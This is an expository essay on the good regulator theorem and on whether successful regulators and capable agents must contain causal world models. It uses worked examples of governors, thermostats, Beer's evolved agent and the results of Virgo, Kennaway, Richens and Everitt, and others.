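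No algorithm can calculate K for every string, so Ruffini suggests estimating it with ordinary compression software, which gives only upper bounds. Compressibility, like entropy, also doesn't distinguish good outcomes from bad ones.

### What each result requires

| Result | What the model is of | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth's memory theorem | the state of S, given earlier data | highest expected utility, smallest adequate memory, varied later tasks | the memory matches the posterior one to one |
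| Internal model principle | the source of the disturbance | the error falls to exactly zero, even if the plant changes | the regulator can generate the disturbance by itself |
| Algorithmic Regulator | the world as a whole | the world and the regulator are deterministic programs, and the regulator makes the record simpler | an upper limit on the probability of each pair, given what its two programs share |

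An animal that only has to stay within limits needn't meet the conditions of Wentworth's theorem or the internal model principle. Suppose a cow can survive a change of one degree and has only the reflex u = −9x. If it starts at its normal temperature, it stays within the limit under any disturbance that never exceeds 10 in either direction. The cow's temperature is rarely exactly normal, and the cow stores nothing for later use. The reflex fits in a program of a few bits, so it can share at most a few bits of information with the weather.

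## How can a system regulate with no visible model?

Like the invented cow that survives on a reflex alone, some real machines regulate without any obvious model. The best known is the governor James Watt fitted to steam engines in the eighteenth century. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used it to argue that minds might work without representations, meaning internal states that stand in for things in the world.

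### Governors, vehicles and evolved agents

*Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998) describes how the governor works. The engine's flywheel turns a vertical spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards, the arms rise, and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When the engine slows down, the arms fall and the valve opens. The regulated outcome is the engine's speed, and the disturbances are changes in load and steam supply.

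Van Gelder compared Watt's governor with an imaginary computational one. The computational governor would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, measure the steam pressure, calculate how far to move the valve, move it, and start again. It would need to store numbers for the speed and the pressure. In Watt's governor, the wheel, arms and valve affect each other continuously, without any calculation.

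The governor can be this simple partly because it uses proportional control. Under a heavier load the engine settles at a slightly lower speed, so the internal model principle doesn't apply.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined even simpler machines in his 1984 book *Vehicles*. One has a light sensor and a motor-driven wheel on each side, and each sensor slows the wheel on its own side. Suppose each wheel's speed is 10 minus that sensor's reading. If a lamp is ahead and to the left, the left sensor might read 6 and the right one 4. The left wheel then runs at 4 and the right wheel at 6, so the vehicle turns left, towards the lamp. The vehicle slows as the light gets brighter and stops when both sensors read 10.

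If someone moves the lamp further away, the vehicle follows and stops at the same brightness. It therefore regulates the brightness at its sensors, and so its distance from the lamp, but its two wires don't record where the lamp is. Braitenberg described his vehicles with words like "love" and "fear", which shows how easily an observer can attribute more to a machine than it contains.

It is harder to see how a system could tell one kind of object from another without representing either. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) studies a simulated agent that does this. The agent has seven distance sensors, five interneurons and two motor neurons, and it slides left and right while circles and diamonds fall towards it. An evolutionary algorithm selected networks that caught the circles and avoided the diamonds. The regulated outcome is the horizontal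 distance between the agent and the object at the end of the fall, which should be small for a circle and large for a diamond.

The best agent averaged 97 per cent over 10,000 random trials. It first centres the object in its field of view and then scans back and forth across it. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent is underneath it. If it is a diamond, the agent makes a large movement away.

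Beer found no circle detectors or corner detectors in the network. The agent's behaviour depended on the object's width, but no combination of interneurons seemed to encode that width. The interneurons were active at several times during both kinds of trial, and their effect depended on what the agent was already doing. The agent's movements also changed what it sensed next, so the discrimination depended on the whole feedback loop between agent and object.

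People often infer that an agent has internal representations when current stimuli can't explain its behaviour. Beer argued that such behaviour requires only internal state, which physical systems generally have. An agent whose state depends on its past can respond differently to the same stimulus and prepare for what usually comes next. He wanted to reserve the word "representation" for internal configurations that we can reliably identify as standing for particular goals or things in the environment.

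One objection is that Beer's task is too easy, because the object is always in view. Planning a journey to a distant city seems to require something that stands in for the city. Beer partly agreed, but pointed out that even in his task the object alone didn't determine the agent's behaviour. His agent shows that sorting objects into categories needn't involve a part for each category, but it doesn't show how an agent could deal with absent objects.

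### Does the governor's arm represent the speed?

Bechtel thinks van Gelder overlooked a representation in the governor. On his account, a representation carries information about something for a user that relies on it. The angle of the arms carries information about the engine's speed, and the valve uses that information. Watt needed the arms because the speed of a flywheel can't move a valve directly.

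One of Van Gelder's replies to this was that the angle doesn't even correlate with the speed unless the engine is running steadily, because the arms lag behind. If we ignore the mass of the rod, an arm 30 centimetres long, hinged at the centre of the spindle, settles at 34 degrees from the vertical when the spindle turns once a second, and at 55 degrees when it turns 1.2 times a second. While the engine is speeding up from one to the other, though, the spindle is turning faster at each angle than it would be if the arm had settled there. Bechtel answered that a representation can be late or mistaken, and that an account of representation ought to allow for this.

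Van Gelder's deepest objection was that the arms and the engine continually determine each other's behaviour, a relationship he considered too subtle for the concept of representation to capture. Bechtel saw no conflict, since one thing can stand in for another while also affecting it.

Bechtel seems right that the arm's angle represents the engine's speed, but we can accept this and still deny that the governor contains a model of the engine. The angle indicates only the speed. We can't use it to predict what the engine will do when the valve closes, or to tell a heavy load from low steam pressure.

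*Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) goes further and describes the governor, van Gelder's example of a system without representations, in terms of active inference. Active inference is Friston's account of perception and action as ways of reducing the mismatch between predictions and sensations. If it fits even the governor, perhaps we should ask when an observer can attribute a model to a system, rather than where in the system the model is.

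### The theorem for embodied agents

Virgo and colleagues prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to its sensors. No particular part of the regulator has to contain these beliefs.

They treat the agent and its environment as two coupled machines that change in steps. The agent has a state x, a function r that gives its action, and a function u that gives its next state. The environment has a state y and a single function e. In each step:

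1. The agent takes the action a = r(x).
2. The environment moves to a new state y′ and produces a sensor reading s, where (y′, s) = e(y, a).
3. The agent moves to the state u(x, s).

As before, the good set G contains the pairs (x, y) that count as success. A regulating set R is a non-empty subset of G that the coupled system never leaves once it has entered. An agent is a good regulator if at least one regulating set exists, but it may still fail if it starts outside that set.

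A belief map, ψ, assigns to each agent state x a set ψ(x) of environment states. The observer interprets an agent in state x as believing that the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x). As in the Bayesian reading of the internal model principle, these beliefs have no probabilities.

The beliefs an observer assigns have to change as a careful person's would. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set B, takes action a and gets reading s. For each state in B, they can work out the next state and the reading it would produce. They then discard the cases with a reading other than s, and the remaining next states form the set update(B, a, s).

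The belief map is consistent if, for every x and s,

update(ψ(x), r(x), s) ⊆ ψ(u(x, s)).

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The new belief may include possibilities that the evidence rules out, as if the person had forgotten something, but it can't exclude any that the evidence leaves open.

To get from a regulating set to a belief map, let ψ(x) contain every y for which (x, y) is in R. The central lemma is that the system never leaves R exactly when this map is consistent:

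1. The system never leaves R if, for every pair (x, y) in R, the next pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in R.
2. A pair (x, y) is in R exactly when y is in ψ(x). So the first condition means that, for every x and every y in ψ(x), the next state y′ is in ψ(u(x, s)).
3. For a given x, we can group the states in ψ(x) by the reading they lead to. The next states that come with reading s form the set update(ψ(x), r(x), s). So the second condition means that this whole set lies in ψ(u(x, s)), which is the definition of consistency.

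Each of these steps also works in reverse, so a regulating set and a consistent set of beliefs describe the same pairs.

The full theorem adds the goal. Let φ(x) be the set of environment states y that satisfy the goal when the agent is in state x, meaning that (x, y) is in G. Then R lies inside G exactly when ψ(x) lies inside φ(x) for every x, so that the agent's attributed beliefs always imply that its goal is satisfied. R is non-empty exactly when at least one ψ(x) is non-empty. Together, these conditions make the agent a good regulator from its own point of view, as the observer describes it.

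The theorem doesn't require the agent to be optimal or to observe its environment fully. But it assumes that nothing happens by chance, and Virgo and colleagues say that extending it to random systems isn't straightforward.

### A thermostat with beliefs

Suppose a thermostat has two states, on and off. In each step, the room warms by one degree if the heater is on and cools by one degree if it is off. The sensor then reports whether the new temperature is below, at or above 20. A reading below 20 switches the heater on, a reading above 20 switches it off, and a reading of exactly 20 changes nothing.

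| State now | Next temperature | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, 19 °C | 20 °C | exactly 20 | on, 20 °C |
| on, 20 °C | 21 °C | above 20 | off, 21 °C |
| off, 21 °C | 20 °C | exactly 20 | off, 20 °C |
| off, 20 °C | 19 °C | below 20 | on, 19 °C |

The system cycles through these four pairs forever. If the good set contains every temperature from 19 to 25 °C, the four pairs form a regulating set. "On" occurs with 19 and 20, so we attribute to it the belief "19 or 20", and by the same rule we attribute to "off" the belief "20 or 21".

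We can check an update by starting from "on", whose belief is "19 or 20". A step of heating makes the temperature 20 or 21. If the sensor then reports exactly 20, the temperature must be 20. The thermostat stays on, and its next belief is again "19 or 20". This includes 20, so the update is consistent, although the thermostat has lost some information. If the sensor reports a temperature above 20, the temperature must be 21, and the thermostat switches to "off", whose belief includes 21.

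The attributed beliefs can be false. If the heater is on in a room at 15 °C, the thermostat is still attributed the belief "19 or 20". After a step of heating, the sensor reports a temperature below 20, which would be impossible if the belief were true. The reading rules out every possibility the belief allowed, so the consistency condition doesn't restrict what the thermostat should believe next. In this case the thermostat recovers anyway, because it keeps heating until the room reaches 21 °C.

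A different regulating set gives different beliefs. With the same good set, the largest regulating set pairs "on" with every temperature from 19 to 24 and "off" with every temperature from 20 to 25. Those ranges are then the beliefs for "on" and "off". An observer who uses this set attributes much vaguer beliefs to the same thermostat.

### When the model is trivial

The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which Virgo and colleagues use to show how trivial a model can be. We can treat a doorstop as an agent with one state, one action and one possible sensor reading. Its only belief is that the environment is in the regulating set. This belief never changes, because an environment that starts in that set stays there. The environment and the set might both be very complicated, but none of that complexity depends on what the doorstop does with its state. The cow that always stands in the barn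 gets the same kind of belief.

The definition of a good regulator also allows success that depends entirely on where the system starts. Suppose the goal is to keep a ball on top of a hill, and the doorstop sits beside it. A perfectly balanced ball stays put if nothing pushes it, so that position alone is a regulating set. The doorstop then counts as a good regulator even though a light breeze would roll the ball away. The definition requires resistance to the breeze only if we include the breeze in the environment, and the regulating set must then allow for everything the breeze might do.

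At the other extreme, Virgo and colleagues imagine a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and gradually rules out suspects. They expect the beliefs the theorem attributes to the detective to reflect what the detective really knows. The difference is that the detective's success depends on complicated two-way interactions between the detective's internal state and the environment.

Beer's agent belongs somewhere in between. In a discrete version of his simulation, an observer could take each state of the network and list the objects and positions that can occur with it in successful trials. Some states might occur only with circles, and the observer could then say that an agent in one of those states believed the object was a circle. This wouldn't conflict with Beer's failure to find a circle detector, because the belief would belong to the state of the whole network.

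Conant and Ashby concluded from their theorem that designers should begin by building a model. Virgo and colleagues don't draw that conclusion from their own theorem. A designer who makes a good regulator by any method, including trial and error, can attribute a model to it afterwards.

### Being a model and having one

The word "model" is ambiguous in another way, which Virgo and colleagues explain with terms from *Being a beast machine* (Seth and Tsakiris, 2018). A system *has* a model if its states encode expectations about something else, and it *is* a model if the system itself corresponds to something else in the right way.

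For example, cows whose ancestors lived through cold winters might have thicker coats. Someone who knew this could infer something about those winters from a cow's coat, so the cow is, in a loose sense, a model of its climate. But the coat doesn't get thicker when a warm day turns cold. A cow that remembers yesterday's wind and prepares for today's has a model in a more ordinary sense, because its expectations change with what happens to it.

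Supporters of the free energy principle often mean the first of these. *The Markov blankets of life* argues that an organism becomes a model of its environment, both through evolution and during its own life, as it comes to embody the regularities around it. *On Bayesian mechanics* explains that "being a model" is shorthand for instantiating the statistical relations that the system's generative model describes.

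*Morphological Computation* objects that treating agents as models in this way confuses the information available to an observer with the information available to the system. For example, a biologist can use the cow's coat to estimate how cold the winters were, but the cow can't consult its coat to decide when to look for shelter. To explain what the cow does, we need to know which information can affect its behaviour, and we can't determine that just from the fact that the cow *is* a model.

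Virgo and colleagues say that their regulators "have" models because each state carries a belief. They admit that, in Seth and Tsakiris's terms, "is a model" might fit just as well, since an observer supplies the interpretation. The thermostat shows why it is unclear which description fits. Its belief changes when its state changes, as we would expect if it had a model. But while it goes round its cycle, the latest sensor reading fixes the temperature exactly, whereas the belief only narrows it to "19 or 20". If an internal representation should add something to what the sensors currently report, this belief doesn't qualify.

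### Patterns and attributions

The observer chooses the goal, the regulating set, and which part of the world to treat as the agent. With small changes to the timing, we could treat the room as the agent and the thermostat as its environment. We would then interpret a room at 20 °C as believing that the thermostat might be on or off, and a room at 19 or 21 °C as being certain which it is.

Virgo and colleagues suggest that biology might justify some of these choices. The good set could be the viability region, meaning exactly those states in which the system still exists. They leave the mathematics for later work. Defining the good set this way would settle only the goal, so the observer would still have to choose the boundary and the regulating set.

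Their defence of attributed beliefs comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can often predict a system by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals, and that this works because the system's behaviour contains real patterns. The thermostat supports this up to a point. Suppose an observer attributes the belief "19" to "on" and "21" to "off". If the room starts at 19, a step of heating takes it to 20, but the thermostat stays on, so its belief is still "19". This interpretation fails whatever the observer prefers, because it doesn't fit how the thermostat and the room behave.

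Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, takes a similar position on the brain. He says that it looks as if the brain is making sense of its inputs under a model of their causes, and that "as if" refers to a mathematical equivalence open to several interpretations. (The free energy principle has its own map from internal states to beliefs, and Virgo and colleagues don't know exactly how it relates to theirs.)

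A sceptic can accept all of this and still say that the beliefs explain nothing. We found the thermostat's beliefs by working out which pairs of states follow one another and then describing those pairs in different words, so the beliefs couldn't tell us anything new about what the thermostat would do. Beer similarly worried that if we define representation so broadly that it means only a correlated internal state, a theory of mind based on that definition would lose its empirical content.

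The sceptic seems right about the thermostat and the doorstop, but the objection is weaker for the detective. Knowing a detective's beliefs lets us predict what he will do, even though we can't list the states of his brain. If we know that a witness has just cleared the butler, for example, we can predict that the detective will stop following the butler. The theorem guarantees that an interpretation exists in all of these cases, but it gives us no way to tell when the interpretation will be useful.

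Virgo and colleagues mention that a numerical measure might rank interpretations. Ruffini's related aim is a practical way to tell whether a cell or an engineered device really runs a model of its world. His measure of shared information would at least distinguish the doorstop from the detective, because the doorstop's program is too short to share much with anything. But it compares whole programs, so an observer couldn't use it to decide which beliefs to attribute to a particular state.

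The theorem does restore the third step of the argument, that good regulation requires a model, but only in a sense that every good regulator satisfies, however simple. It also places few constraints on what the model must get right, because the consistency condition tests each belief only against the action that the agent actually takes in that state. In the thermostat's cycle, the heater is never off at 19 °C. We could therefore attribute to the thermostat a model in which switching the heater off at 19 °C makes the room jump to 30 °C, and its beliefs would pass every test.

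## Why would the model have to be causal?

A thermostat can have consistent beliefs and still be wrong about the effects of every action it never takes. An agent that chooses between actions needs to know more, because it has to compare what would happen after each one, including those it rejects. It can't reliably learn this from records of what usually happens together, because successful regulation makes such records misleading.

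Suppose each unit of heating raises the temperature of a house by one degree. The house starts each night at 20 °C, and on four nights the weather would cool it by 0, 5, 10 and 15 degrees without heating. One thermostat supplies exactly as much heat as the weather removes, while a weaker one supplies 80 per cent as much.

| Cooling by the weather | Heating, exact thermostat | Indoor temperature | Heating, weaker thermostat | Indoor temperature |
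|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 °C | 0 | 20 °C |
| 5 | 5 | 20 °C | 4 | 19 °C |
| 10 | 10 | 20 °C | 8 | 18 °C |
| 15 | 15 | 20 °C | 12 | 17 °C |

With the exact thermostat, the temperature is the same however much the heater runs, so the records show no relation between heating and warmth. With the weaker thermostat, the relation has the wrong sign, because the room is one degree colder for every 4 extra units of heating. Someone who concluded from this that heating cools the room might turn it off on the coldest night, and the temperature would drop to 5 °C.

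Recording the weather as well doesn't help. Each heater always runs at the same level in the same weather, so neither set of records contains two nights that differ only in the heating.

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that causation without correlation occurs wherever there are control systems. Methods for inferring causes from records usually assume "faithfulness", which means that two variables are uncorrelated only when the causal graph guarantees it. The usual defence is that separate effects would cancel exactly only by an unlikely coincidence. In a control system, however, the regulator's function is to produce this cancellation, which persists when the system's parameters change.

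His simplest example is an integral controller that doesn't sense the disturbance. The regulated variable is the sum of its output and the disturbance. He simulated it for 1,000 seconds with a randomly varying disturbance, and found these correlations:

| Pair of variables | Direct causal link? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| output and regulated variable | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| disturbance and regulated variable | yes | 0.043 |
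| output and disturbance | no | −0.999 |

Kennaway estimated that correlations below about 0.05 in these simulations were indistinguishable from zero. The only strong correlation was therefore between the two variables with no direct link.

Complete records would still show how this system works, because the output and the disturbance always add up to the regulated variable. But when a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation between the measured sum and the regulated variable fell from 1 to 0.13. A better regulator lowers the correlation further, because the regulated variable then varies less relative to the noise.

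Even an experiment can mislead someone who doesn't know that a regulator is present. Kennaway's example is a lit candle placed near a thermostat. The thermostat senses only its own temperature, which the candle raises, so the furnace runs less and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who didn't know about the thermostat might look for a device in the furnace that detects candles.

### Seeing and setting

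A choice is an intervention, like giving a cow the drug that makes it shiver in any weather, so an agent needs to know the effect of setting a variable. In the house with the weaker thermostat, if we see the heater supplying 12 units, we can infer that the room is at 17 °C. But if we set the heater to 12 units on a night picked at random from the four, the room will be at 24.5 °C on average.

One of the two temperatures is a cause of heating and the other is an effect, and correlation alone doesn't show which is which. Heating and cold weather go together in both houses, but turning off the heater doesn't warm the street. An agent choosing how much heat to supply has to treat the weather as a cause of its past behaviour and the room's temperature as an effect of what it does.

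This argument shows that a chooser needs to know at least one causal fact, the effect of its action on the outcome, but not that it needs a causal model of the rest of its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a much stronger result for agents that keep choosing well when the environment changes.

### Choosing well after a change

Richens and Everitt represent a task as a causal graph with two extra variables, the agent's decision and its utility. Each variable the agent can observe has an arrow into the decision. A policy specifies a decision for each observation, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy.

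For example, a farmer decides each evening whether to put a blanket on a cow in a shed. The shed's vent may be open or closed, and the air may be draughty or still, but the farmer can't observe either from the farmhouse. With the blanket, the cow's comfort is 6 in any conditions. Without it, the cow's comfort is 10 in still air and 0 in a draught. The vent is open on half of all nights. There is a draught on 80 per cent of the nights when the vent is open and 30 per cent of those when it is closed.

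Two causal explanations fit these figures equally well. An open vent might let the draught in, or a draught might blow the vent open. On an ordinary night, the farmer should use the blanket whichever is true, because there is a draught on 55 per cent of nights overall and leaving the blanket off gives an average comfort of 4.5.

Then someone nails the vent shut. If the vent was letting the draught in, the probability of a draught drops to 0.3, and the farmer should leave the blanket off, which gives an average comfort of 7. If draughts were opening the vent, the probability stays at 0.55, and she should still use the blanket. She can know all the frequencies and still not know whether to use it. The wrong choice lowers her average comfort by 1 unit in the first case and 1.5 in the second.

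Nailing the vent shut is what Richens and Everitt call a local intervention. It changes a variable by a rule that refers only to that variable's value, for example by fixing it, reversing it or adding a constant. They leave out rules that refer to other variables, because such a rule might conflict with the direction of the arrows that the theorem is supposed to reveal. They also allow mixtures, in which each of several interventions happens with a given probability, and shifts that hide some of the agent's observations. The agent knows which shift has occurred, but can't practise in the new conditions.

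They make two main assumptions about the task:

1. The decision doesn't affect any environmental variable that influences the utility. The blanket satisfies this because it changes neither the vent nor the draught, and we can count the warmth it gives the cow as part of the utility.
2. No single policy is best whatever the probabilities in the environment. The farmer's task satisfies this too, since she should use the blanket if draughts are common and leave it off if they are rare.

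The theorem is that, for almost all such tasks, the best policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that influences the utility. The exceptions are tasks that depend on exact coincidences in the numbers, such as one where a variable affects how widely another varies but never affects the expected utility.

### The switching point

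The proof finds these probabilities by gradually adjusting a mixture until the agent changes its decision. Suppose we want to know how likely a draught is when someone nails the vent open. We know how the farmer values each outcome, but we can see only whether she uses the blanket.

1. Call the unknown probability r. When someone nails the vent open, the farmer uses the blanket.
2. Find a condition in which she would do the opposite. If someone also seals the shed so that the air is still, she leaves the blanket off.
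3. Mix the two. With probability q someone only nails the vent open, and otherwise they also seal the shed.
4. Without the blanket, the cow's expected comfort is now 10(1 − qr), because a draught occurs with probability qr. With the blanket it is 6.
5. These are equal when qr = 0.4. If the farmer starts using the blanket when q passes 0.5, then r must be 0.8.

Richens and Everitt's algorithm finds the switching point by trying many random values of q and counting how often each decision occurs. If the vent lets the draught in, the method gives these results:

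| Intervention | Farmer's decision | Mixed with | Switching point | Probability of a draught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vent nailed open | blanket | still air | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| vent nailed shut | no blanket | certain draught | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| none | blanket | still air | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The first two rows show that the vent affects the draught, because the probability of a draught depends on whether someone nails the vent open or shut. If draughts opened the vent instead, nailing it would leave the probability at 0.55. The last row then lets us calculate the fraction of the time the vent is open, v, from 0.8v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.55, which gives v = 0.5.

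The full proof works backwards through the graph in the same way. It begins with the variables that affect the utility directly, then finds the probabilities for their causes, and so on. While working through one chain of causes, it fixes the variables outside that chain. So the farmer's decisions about a blanket reveal relations between variables she can't see, even though each decision has only two possible values. They reveal nothing about effects that don't influence the cow's comfort, such as what the draught does to the hay.

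Richens and Everitt's proof also uses faithfulness, which Kennaway showed fails in control systems. His objection has less force here because the agent has to cope with interventions. If someone sets the heater and the weather separately in our house example, the heater's effect on the room is no longer hidden. But the theorem assumes a graph without loops, so it doesn't directly cover an environment with continuous feedback.

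### Small regret and the converse

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt proved a second version for agents whose regret is at most δ under every one of the shifts. The probabilities we recover from these agents are approximate, and for small δ the maximum error grows in proportion to δ.

In the example, a farmer who may lose up to 0.5 units of comfort can switch anywhere between q = 0.44 and q = 0.56, because the two decisions are almost equally good in that range. From her choices, we could conclude only that r is between 0.71 and 0.91. If she may lose only up to 0.1, the range for r narrows to between 0.78 and 0.82. This uncertainty can hide weak causal links. If opening the vent raised the probability of a draught only from 0.79 to 0.81, we might not be able to tell that the vent made any difference, even from the choices of a farmer who may lose only 0.1.

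The converse is easier to show. Someone with the correct causal model can calculate the best policy under any of these shifts, and a slightly wrong model still yields a policy with slight regret. The model also works for other goals that depend on the same variables. If the farmer used the shed to dry hay, which needs moving air, she could work out when to act without collecting new data. Together, the two results mean that learning to cope with every local shift is equivalent to learning a causal model.

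This equivalence limits what an agent can learn from passive experience. Whatever learning method the farmer uses, the frequencies of draughts and open vents on ordinary nights aren't enough to make her reliably right when someone nails the vent shut. She also needs either an assumption about causes or data from nights when something moved the vent or the draught independently.

Richens and Everitt tested their recovery method in simulation, on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had one decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, like the farmer's shed. They measured how errors in the recovered graph and probabilities varied with the regret bound, using random guessing as a baseline. Two variables are the fewest for which an arrow's direction can matter, and the method is given the list of variables and the utility function. The experiment shows how to extract a causal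 model from policies that already cope with shifts, but it does not test whether ordinary training produces such policies in larger environments.

### When actions change the environment

The assumption that decisions don't affect the environment is a serious restriction here, because regulators work by affecting their environment. A heater changes the room's temperature, which determines how comfortable the room is. Richens and Everitt acknowledged that their theorem excluded most control tasks, but they expected the result to extend to such tasks because the assumption mainly simplified the proofs.

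Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that the conclusion still holds when actions affect the environment. One of their examples is a factory robot that moves around, uses tools and transforms products. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which changes the flow of the traffic it drives through. This extension brings the theorem much closer to regulation, but it keeps the original's demanding requirement that the agent choose well under a large set of shifts. The algorithm in Ceriscioli and Mohan's proof also relies on an oracle that supplies optimal policies.

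Regulators also rarely know exactly what has changed. Richens and Everitt reply that knowing the shift can't make the task harder. An agent that copes without this information could be given it and ignore it, so any knowledge the task requires when the shift is known is also required when it is unknown.

In *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) consider how an agent with a causal model could plan when it doesn't know what shift has occurred. The agent would keep a joint belief about the present state and what has changed, and update it after each observation. Observations may never settle what has changed. For example, if a fair coin begins to land heads three quarters of the time, something might be turning half of the tails into heads, or it might be turning all of the tails into heads and half of the heads into tails.

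### Many goals in one environment

An agent might also need a model because it has many different goals, even if its environment never changes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, studied this case in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities. The agent can see the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. They define a world model as an approximation of those probabilities.

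A goal can be a single condition, such as eventually reaching a certain state, or a sequence of conditions to satisfy in order. The number of conditions in the sequence is its depth, n. The agent must also handle goals that offer a choice between two sequences. It has a failure rate of at most δ if its probability of achieving each goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability.

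The method for recovering the model uses these either-or goals. Suppose a robot can strike a match to light a stove, and we want to know how often this works. We give it ten attempts and have it commit to lighting the stove either at most k times or more than k times. Its first action shows which it has chosen.

If each attempt works with probability 0.8, the chance of at most seven successes is 0.32, and the chance of at most eight is 0.62. An optimal robot therefore bets on "more than k" when k is 7 or less and on "at most k" when k is 8 or more. From the switch at 8, we can infer that the probability of lighting the stove is between about 0.74 and 0.84. With 100 attempts, a switch at 80 would narrow the range to 0.794–0.804.

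For a true transition probability P, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in the recovered probability is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the stove, where P is 0.8, the largest possible errors are:

| Failure rate δ | Depth 11 | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

Even a poor agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue long enough goals. Suppose a robot chooses between betting that a stove will light more than k times in 1,000 attempts and betting that it won't. A robot with a failure rate of 0.9 may choose a bet with a 9 per cent chance of success over one with a 91 per cent chance. But the stove will light close to 800 times, and one of the bets has less than a 9 per cent chance once k is more than about 17 away from 800. The robot must therefore switch bets at some k between about 783 and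 817, which gives the stove's probability of lighting to within 0.02.

The bound is much weaker for rare events. If an action causes a fire with probability 0.001, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 at depth 101 could be wrong about that probability by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value. An agent can therefore be competent at many tasks and still know little about unlikely accidents.

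Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using records of random behaviour. Agents trained on longer records could handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the goal depth the agents could handle. Every agent failed completely at some goals at every depth, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply. The method still worked because the agents' average regret was low, at 4 per cent or less for the depths used in the comparison.

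The result does not hold for agents whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues proved that even when such an agent is optimal, we can learn nothing from its choices about the size of any particular transition probability. If an optimal robot with two kinds of match always picks the long ones, we can infer that they are at least as likely to light the stove as the short ones. But the probabilities could be 0.9 and 0.8, or 0.2 and 0.1, and the robot can choose optimally without knowing which.

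### How causal is this model?

The recovered probabilities are causal in the sense an agent needs for choosing actions, because they specify the effects of each action. They don't include all the causal relations in the environment. Suppose the agent sees the vent and the draught change together within a single time step. It can know the probability of every combination after each of its actions and plan perfectly, without knowing whether the vent affects the draught or the reverse. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

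In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) adds that neither kind of success generally reveals counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. Suppose long and short matches each light the stove half the time. Perhaps both work on dry days and neither on damp ones, or long matches work only on dry days and short ones only on damp days. If the agent can't observe dampness, the probabilities for each action are the same in both cases. But if a long match has just worked, a short one would certainly have worked in the first case and failed in the second.

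Nayebi also drops several assumptions from the 2025 theorem. His agents can choose at random, and only their average regret has to be low. If an agent's regret is 10 per cent and it chooses at random between bets with 0.8 and 0.2 chances of winning, it can pick the worse bet at most about 13 per cent of the time, so its choices still carry information. But deeper goals no longer remove all of the error. An agent with an average regret of 5 per cent might fail every test of one transition in twenty, and longer tests wouldn't reveal the transitions it had never learned.

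When the agent can't see the full state, different hidden mechanisms can produce the same observations, so its behaviour may not reveal which mechanism is the true one. Nayebi instead proves that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that call for clearly different bets. This resembles Wentworth's result about a memory for unknown tasks, but doesn't require the agent to be optimal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the 2025 theorem to these settings.

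*World Models in Pieces* (2026) starts from the observation that no general agent is equally good at everything. It therefore gives a separate guarantee for each transition, based on how well the agent performs on goals that test that transition. This seems more realistic for animals, which may know a lot about the effects of walking and almost nothing about the effects of fire. Nayebi notes more generally that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test.

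### From capable agents to regulators

Richens and Everitt describe their theorem as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. It is more informative than Conant and Ashby's, because a constant response can't satisfy it, but it applies to a much smaller class of regulators.

An agent that senses the right variable may not need to adapt, and so may not need a causal model. Suppose the farmer has a sensor that tells her whether there is a draught. Her best policy is to use the blanket when the sensor detects a draught and leave it off otherwise, whether the vent is free, nailed open or nailed shut. She doesn't need to know that the shed has a vent. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes that no single policy is best in every environment. The farmer would need the model again if the sensor broke, which is why shifts that hide observations matter to the proof.

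Error-controlled regulators take advantage of this. Kennaway's controller holds its variable steady without sensing disturbances or modelling their causes. He argues that a controller relying only on sensed disturbances would do worse, because it would not oppose the disturbances it failed to sense or correct mistakes in its model. A model can improve a controller's performance, but on his account control is impossible without sensing the controlled variable.

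His controller does depend on one causal fact, which is that increasing its output raises rather than lowers the regulated variable. A thermostat depends on the same fact about heating, but it doesn't have to learn or represent it, because a designer wired it the right way round.

Evolution can supply the sign for an animal. A cow that made less heat when it got cold would probably die before it had calves. Natural selection therefore favours reflexes according to their actual effects rather than the correlations that regulation produces. The resulting reflex fits the causal structure of the world, but the cow needn't be able to work out what would happen if that structure changed.

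The theorems for capable agents also leave open how an agent stores its model. They show that an outsider could calculate the model from the agent's choices under enough shifts, or for enough goals. Richens and colleagues state that this doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what it knows in a deeper sense. A table listing the right policy for every shift would contain the same information.

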